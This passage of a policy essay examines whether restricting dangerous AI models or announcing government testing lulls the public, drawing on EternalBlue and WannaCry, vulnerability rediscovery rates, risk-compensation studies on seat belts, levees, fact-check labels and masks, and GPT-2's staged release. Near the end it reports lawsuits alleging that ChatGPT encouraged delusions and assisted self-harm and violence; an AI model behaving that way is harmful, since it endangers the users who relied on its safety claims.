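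Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune that week against slowing such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies, which cited Goldwasser in their statement, have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their experience supports it, because two laboratories independently found weaknesses within a few months. A pause could also prevent researchers from finding flaws in the new methods everyone is moving to.

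There is still a good case for a short pause. A mathematical shortcut can fit in a few pages, so it is even easier to steal than a model's weights. Replacing encryption can take years, and anyone who has recorded old messages may be able to read them once an attack becomes practical, so each month of delay protects some secrets for longer. If the attack takes enormous computing power to run, limits on chips might keep it from small groups for a while even after the idea spreads. A pause by two or three American companies would be most valuable if no other laboratory was close, and the NSA may know better than outsiders whether any is.

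### When the protector also wants to attack

The NSA advises Americans on how to protect their communications and breaks other countries' codes. A newly discovered weakness is useful for both jobs, but only until people fix it. The agency's past attempts to secure a way into commercial encryption, including key escrow, give people some reason to be suspicious. In its favour, the agency urged a rapid upgrade in December, sooner than the companies had expected. But the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and outsiders can't check whether a wish to keep spying affected the timing.

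Exploits that a government keeps secret can spread too. The NSA built an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows, and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. After learning that some of its tools had been stolen, the agency apparently warned the company, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself, locked people's files and demanded a ransom.

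WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, and health officials estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when the attack began. Earlier disclosure would have given hospitals years to install the fix, but many machines were still unprotected after two months, so disclosure alone would not have been enough.

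An exploit can also spread because its owner uses it. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a group with links to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Symantec thought the group might have observed an attack and reconstructed the tools from it. The theft of an AI model from a government's network could have worse consequences than the theft of an exploit. Microsoft could block EternalBlue by fixing one flaw, but a stolen model could keep finding new ones.

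Governments justify keeping some software flaws secret because the flaws help them track terrorists and foreign armies, and because nobody else may find them. The second reason depends on how often others find the same flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also in 2017, put the annual rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. If the rate stayed constant, a flaw would have about a 75% chance of remaining exclusive for five years at 5.7%, and 33% at 20%. If AI raised the rate to 50%, the chance would fall to 3%. As more people obtain models that can find flaws, secret flaws will become less useful to spies sooner and expose the public to more attackers.

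In the United States, a panel of officials from intelligence and civilian agencies decides which flaws to disclose. The government reported disclosing 39 in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it kept secret. A panel used to such numbers could not carefully debate each of the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's participants found in less than six months. Requiring agencies to disclose every flaw by a fixed deadline, unless the panel approves an exception, would work better for large numbers.

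Such a rule would be easier to trust if a civilian body tested the models and decided when to warn the public, with the NSA as an adviser. Britain has partly done this by placing AISI in a science ministry. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps hospitals and companies defend themselves, is part of GCHQ, the agency that also breaks foreign codes.

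## Whether claims of control make the public less watchful

A hospital manager who hears that Anthropic has withheld a dangerous model, or that the government tests new models before release, might decide that replacing an old server can wait. The control would then have left the hospital less protected when the capability spreads. If many organisations reacted this way, even a successful delay could do little good.

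The worry is that when an official or a company says a danger is under control, people believe it and take fewer precautions or press less for oversight, so that if the control fails, the harm is greater than it would have been without the reassurance. Researchers can test the parts of this causal claim. A survey can measure what people believe, but showing that a reassuring claim changed their behaviour requires comparing them with similar people who never heard it.

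### Cars, medicine bottles and levees

Injury researchers use the term "risk compensation" for the idea that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions, as James Hedlund put it in a lecture on preventing injuries.

The best-known example is the economist Sam Peltzman's study of the first US car safety rules, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). From 1966 the government required seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and found no overall reduction in deaths. In his analysis, extra deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, cancelled out the lives saved inside them. He told Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), that the rules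 had caused more accidents, with other factors held constant.

Other researchers disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which the rules had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but its effect was much smaller than the benefit of the equipment. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no riskier driving.

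According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some offsetting behaviour but relied on aggregate figures, such as national totals. Such figures cannot show whether the drivers who got seat belts were the ones who drove faster. Peltzman may well have been right that some drivers took more risks, but the later studies make it unlikely that the extra risk cancelled the whole benefit.

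A reassuring safety measure might also make people careless about things it doesn't cover. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reported in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that there was an alarming upward trend in children swallowing painkillers. He thought some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, while others kept bottles within reach because they were supposedly childproof. He also thought parents had become less careful with medicines in general, including those without the new caps.

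*Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the rule, gives a much more favourable account. It estimates that the packaging has saved about 700 children since the early 1970s, after allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The two findings are partly compatible, because Viscusi counted poisonings and the agency counted deaths, and a child who gets a difficult bottle open may swallow fewer pills. If the agency is right, the caps were well worth having even if they made some parents careless.

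The evidence from levees is stronger. A levee keeps out ordinary floods but not the largest ones, so people who live behind it still need insurance. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, compared US areas before and after a levee was finished and found that the number of households with flood insurance fell by 20%. Price changes cannot explain the drop, because insurance prices do not change until the government certifies a levee, which often never happens. Some of the drop was sensible, though, because the levee had made floods less likely.

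People also build more behind levees. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees increased the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, matched decades of land-use maps with a national list of levees. After a levee was built, towns on the flood plain expanded 62% faster than before, while expansion in the surrounding county sped up by 29%. Part of this difference may be because towns that expected to grow were more likely to build levees.

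People who live behind levees often misjudge the danger that remains. A "100-year" levee protects against a flood so large that its chance of happening in any year is 1%. The chance of a bigger one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, surveyed a new housing development in Stockton, California, where the land was around or below sea level and most respondents had a university degree. Only 114 households replied, 23% of those surveyed, and 65% of them thought their risk of flooding was low or zero. Most thought a flood was about as likely as a house fire, which has about a 4% chance over the same 30 years. Nobody had surveyed the residents before the levee existed, so the study cannot show that the levee caused their optimism. But the government had declared that they did not live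 on a flood plain, and nobody was required to tell them that they could still be flooded.

A levee may be worth building even when it makes people careless. Expected damage is the chance of a flood multiplied by the damage it would do. If a levee cuts the yearly chance from 4% to 1%, expected damage falls unless each flood becomes more than four times as destructive. A levee keeps working for decades, but withholding an AI model lowers the chance of an attack only until someone publishes an equally capable one. A hospital that skipped security repairs in the meantime is then worse off than if it had never heard of the restriction.

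### False headlines without a warning

In 2017 Facebook attached warnings to news stories that fact-checkers had disputed. Fact-checkers could examine only a small fraction of posts, so most false stories had no warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues suspected that readers would take the lack of a warning as a sign that a story was true.

A little probability theory explains why a reasonable person might do this. Suppose a reader thinks that a headline has a probability *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers have examined a share *c* of all headlines and put a warning on every false one they found. (The researchers' own model also allows the checkers to make mistakes.) True headlines never get a warning, while a false one escapes with probability 1 − *c*. The probability that a headline without a warning is true is then

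*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

If *p* and *c* are both 50%, the reader's confidence in the headline rises to 67%, even though nobody may have checked it.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines, chosen at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the other group, those with a warning scored 0.187 and those without one scored 0.229. The increase from 0.220 to 0.229 was small but statistically significant. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

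The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much more obvious warning: the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. In that group, the effect on unstamped headlines disappeared and even slightly reversed, because people could now see that nobody had checked them.

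Overall, the warnings still reduced the sharing of false headlines, from 29.8% to about 21%. If the effects on marked and unmarked headlines stayed the same size at any level of coverage, warnings would increase overall sharing only if they covered less than about a third of false headlines. In practice, the effect on unmarked headlines would probably shrink as coverage fell, because readers who know that checkers examine very few headlines have less reason to trust an unmarked one.

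The headline experiments are the closest match in this research to how governments and companies now control AI. Seat belts protect everyone who wears them and levees protect every house behind them, but AI controls cover only some models, and the public can rarely tell an untested model from one that passed. The US government's voluntary review, for example, reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Suppose a town clerk thinks that any new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and has heard that the government tests half of new models and stops the dangerous ones it finds. By the formula above, the clerk should be 67% confident that a model without a warning is safe. But if the model is open-weight, the government didn't review it before release, and the clerk should still be only 50% confident.

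The parallel fits best for someone choosing which model to use. It is weaker for a hospital defending itself, because the hospital doesn't choose the attacker's model. The hospital's risk is that its managers hear about one company's restriction and assume it covers every model an attacker could get, much as the parents in Viscusi's study may have become less careful with bottles that had no safety cap.

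### Helmets, vaccines and masks

In medicine and public health, researchers have repeatedly looked for risk compensation and mostly not found it. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

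Many of these studies compared people who chose to wear a helmet with people who chose not to. Careful people are more likely to wear one, which could hide some risk compensation. Three experiments avoided this problem by observing the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the reviewers judged that none of them supported risk compensation. One did find that regular helmet users rode more slowly without one. The reviewers do not count this as support because it does not show that putting a helmet on makes anyone ride faster, though a less strict reader might give it some weight.

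In one of the two supportive studies, a laboratory experiment called *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks when inflating a balloon on a screen, although the helmet could not protect them in that task. The task is very different from riding in traffic, so the result may not apply there.

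*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) gathers reviews of several other measures. A review of 20 studies found that people vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, were if anything less likely to have unprotected sex. Trials of pills that prevent HIV infection found no significant increase in other sexually transmitted infections. Among people offered the pills, chlamydia was 3% less common and syphilis 8% more common, and chance could explain either difference. However, some of these trials are a poor test of false security because they gave the comparison group a placebo, and participants who do not know whether they are taking the real drug have little reason to behave differently from one another.

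The same article looked at six randomised trials of face masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. People who received masks did not wash their hands less, and in two of the trials they reported washing them more. Mantzari and colleagues conclude that fear of risk compensation has done more damage than risk compensation itself, because it has delayed useful protection. The same could happen with AI if officials rejected a worthwhile restriction only because it might make people complacent.

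Research from later in the pandemic was less reassuring. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used location data from Americans' phones and found that after states and counties mandated masks, residents spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. The researchers could not tell whether this led to more infections overall. A Dutch study, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, found no evidence that people took more risks when they wore masks in public.

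### When people relax

Some of these results may differ because some precautions are more burdensome than others. Washing one's hands takes 20 seconds, so someone who wears a mask gains almost nothing by skipping it. Staying at home for months is miserable and flood insurance costs money every year, so people are glad of a reason to give them up. Replacing a hospital's old equipment is also expensive, and a manager who has to choose between buying a server and hiring a nurse may be glad to hear that the danger has passed.

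It also seems to matter whether people think that they themselves are safer or that their society is. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found that people's behaviour was largely unrelated to whether they had been vaccinated, but that they took more risks while vaccination was rising in the population as a whole. Restrictions on AI models offer this collective kind of protection. People can't feel it working, as they can with a seat belt, so they depend on what officials and companies tell them.

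People can respond to a protection only if they notice it, and only by changing precautions they control. A patient may have heard that the government tests AI models, but patients do not install updates on hospital computers. The public can, however, demand that hospitals receive money for security or that legislators require independent audits. Complacency could therefore weaken security directly among managers and engineers, but among voters it would act through politics, by reducing these demands.

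Rules can keep people careful whatever they believe. Ding and colleagues found that building behind levees stopped speeding up in the late 1970s and that the effect then reversed. They attribute this to laws that discouraged building on flood plains. If a hospital had to install important security updates within a week, its manager's opinion of AI companies would matter less.

By these standards, controls on AI look more like levees than helmets, because the protection is collective and hard to see, and the precautions are burdensome. But this is only an analogy, and a study of AI could easily produce a different result.

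### What research on AI can tell us

A few experiments have tested how labels affect people's trust in AI products. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it did not change how people judged particular driving situations.

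Evidence on whether official seals of approval increase trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites earlier work in which labels certifying an AI system had no effect on trust. It also cites research in which a security seal made online shoppers more trusting. None of these experiments tested whether people take fewer precautions after being told that a company has withheld a dangerous model.

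Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could recruit several hundred hospital IT managers and show a random half of them an accurate news report about a restricted release. Both groups would then divide a security budget, and a few months later the researchers could check how quickly the managers had installed important updates. A third group could read the same report with an added sentence about how soon attackers might have a similar model.

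In a nationally representative US survey of 1,099 people from 2023, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Those who trusted the government more were more likely to support these measures. The finding about companies could mean that their reassurances weakened the demand for regulation, but people who already disliked regulation may have been more inclined to trust companies.

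Most Americans were worried about AI in 2026. AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

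These polls are evidence against any claim that safety pledges and restricted releases had made the public complacent, but they don't settle the question because nobody knows how worried people would have been without those measures. The polls also followed a summer of alarming news, including the attack on Hugging Face, which may have outweighed any reassurance. Even people who are worried don't always prepare. In Stockton, 47% of the households said they were somewhat concerned about flooding, yet most still rated their risk as low. People who fear that AI will end humanity may also neglect basic precautions, such as updating a home router.

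Courts are now considering whether OpenAI's reassurances about ChatGPT were misleading. Eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

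These are allegations, and they concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, not the spread of a capability. But they describe a similar chain of events, in which a company says its product is safe and customers rely on it. The evidence in these cases may reveal what OpenAI knew when it made its safety claims. Showing a lulling effect would also require evidence that parents supervised their children less because of those claims, and a court could rule against the company without addressing that question.

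### Warnings that people stop believing

Too much alarm can also leave people unprepared. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam on a large scale, so it published only a much smaller version. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates of Brown University had published their own version, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

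Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention, and newspapers enjoyed writing about an AI that was "too dangerous to release". In hindsight the company was right that machines would soon write persuasive text cheaply, but GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study how to detect such text. It also gave sceptics an example to cite whenever a developer withheld a model. In April 2026, anyone who remembered GPT-2 had a reason to dismiss the warning about Mythos Preview, even though that model could already build working attacks.

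Research on tornadoes suggests that false alarms can lead to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US areas with different rates of recent false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people. Weather services issue many warnings a year, and people soon learn whether each one was right. AI developers issue few, and a warning can fail to come true because defenders acted on it, so the public may mistake a success for a false alarm.

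Labels carry a similar risk. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that people can easily lose trust in the labels if some turn out to be wrong. If an agency declares a model safe and withdraws the statement a month later, fewer people may listen to its next warning.

Talk of inevitability might also discourage people, because a small-town official who hears that nobody can stop a capability from spreading could conclude that defence is hopeless too. Research on health campaigns supports this concern. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. Otherwise, people tended to respond defensively, for example by denying the problem. August doubts that a pause in AI development will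 come, but avoids discouraging readers by proposing measures that would work without one.

There is less reason to fear that warnings about extreme dangers distract people from everyday ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people read about AI as a threat to human existence. They became more concerned about catastrophes and no less concerned about harms that AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds no sign that attention to present harms has fallen as talk of extinction has grown. Neither result shows how legislators or agencies divide their time and money, which are more limited than people's capacity for concern.

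### Announcing a control without overstating it

The claim "we have this under control" is almost always too vague to be true. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is a matter of degree, and that one should always ask who has it and at what level. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic controlled who could use Mythos Preview, but not whether another company would build something similar or whether a clinic had updated its software. An honest announcement distinguishes what the company controls from what it doesn't.

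The announcement should also give an expected end date. "Months ahead" is easy to misread, just as many people think a "100-year flood" cannot happen again for 99 years. In April, Epoch AI's latest general estimate put the best open-weight models about three months behind, so an announcement could have advised hospitals to be ready by July for attackers with a similar tool. That date would have been about seven weeks early. A range of dates would be more accurate and would reduce the risk of another GPT-2 if July passed quietly. The company or agency should update the range as new models appear and say promptly if the control has failed. These updates are much less useful when incidents are disclosed late.

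The headline experiments suggest how to describe the gaps. A government that tests some models could publish a list that sorts models into tested and cleared, tested and restricted, and not tested. Readers could then see that the lack of a warning on an untested model is not evidence that it is safe. The list would also need to explain what "cleared" covers, because people in the second headline experiment were more willing to share true headlines that had a stamp of approval. A model may have passed a test of its hacking skills in June without anyone having tested its knowledge of pathogens, and a better scaffold could make the June result obsolete by September.

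Most importantly, an announcement should tell people what they still have to do. The fixes from Glasswing, for example, protect only the people who install them. A useful notice to a hospital would list the updates to install first, give a deadline and a phone number for help, and say plainly that the hospital still needs the updates even though the model is restricted.

Careful wording has a limited effect when an official rule implies the opposite. In the United States, once a levee is certified, the houses behind it are no longer in the official flood plain and no longer have to be insured against flooding, so the families in Stockton had no official reason to think about the 26%. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to relax a hospital's security requirements, or cut its budget for meeting them, because a company has agreed to withhold a model.
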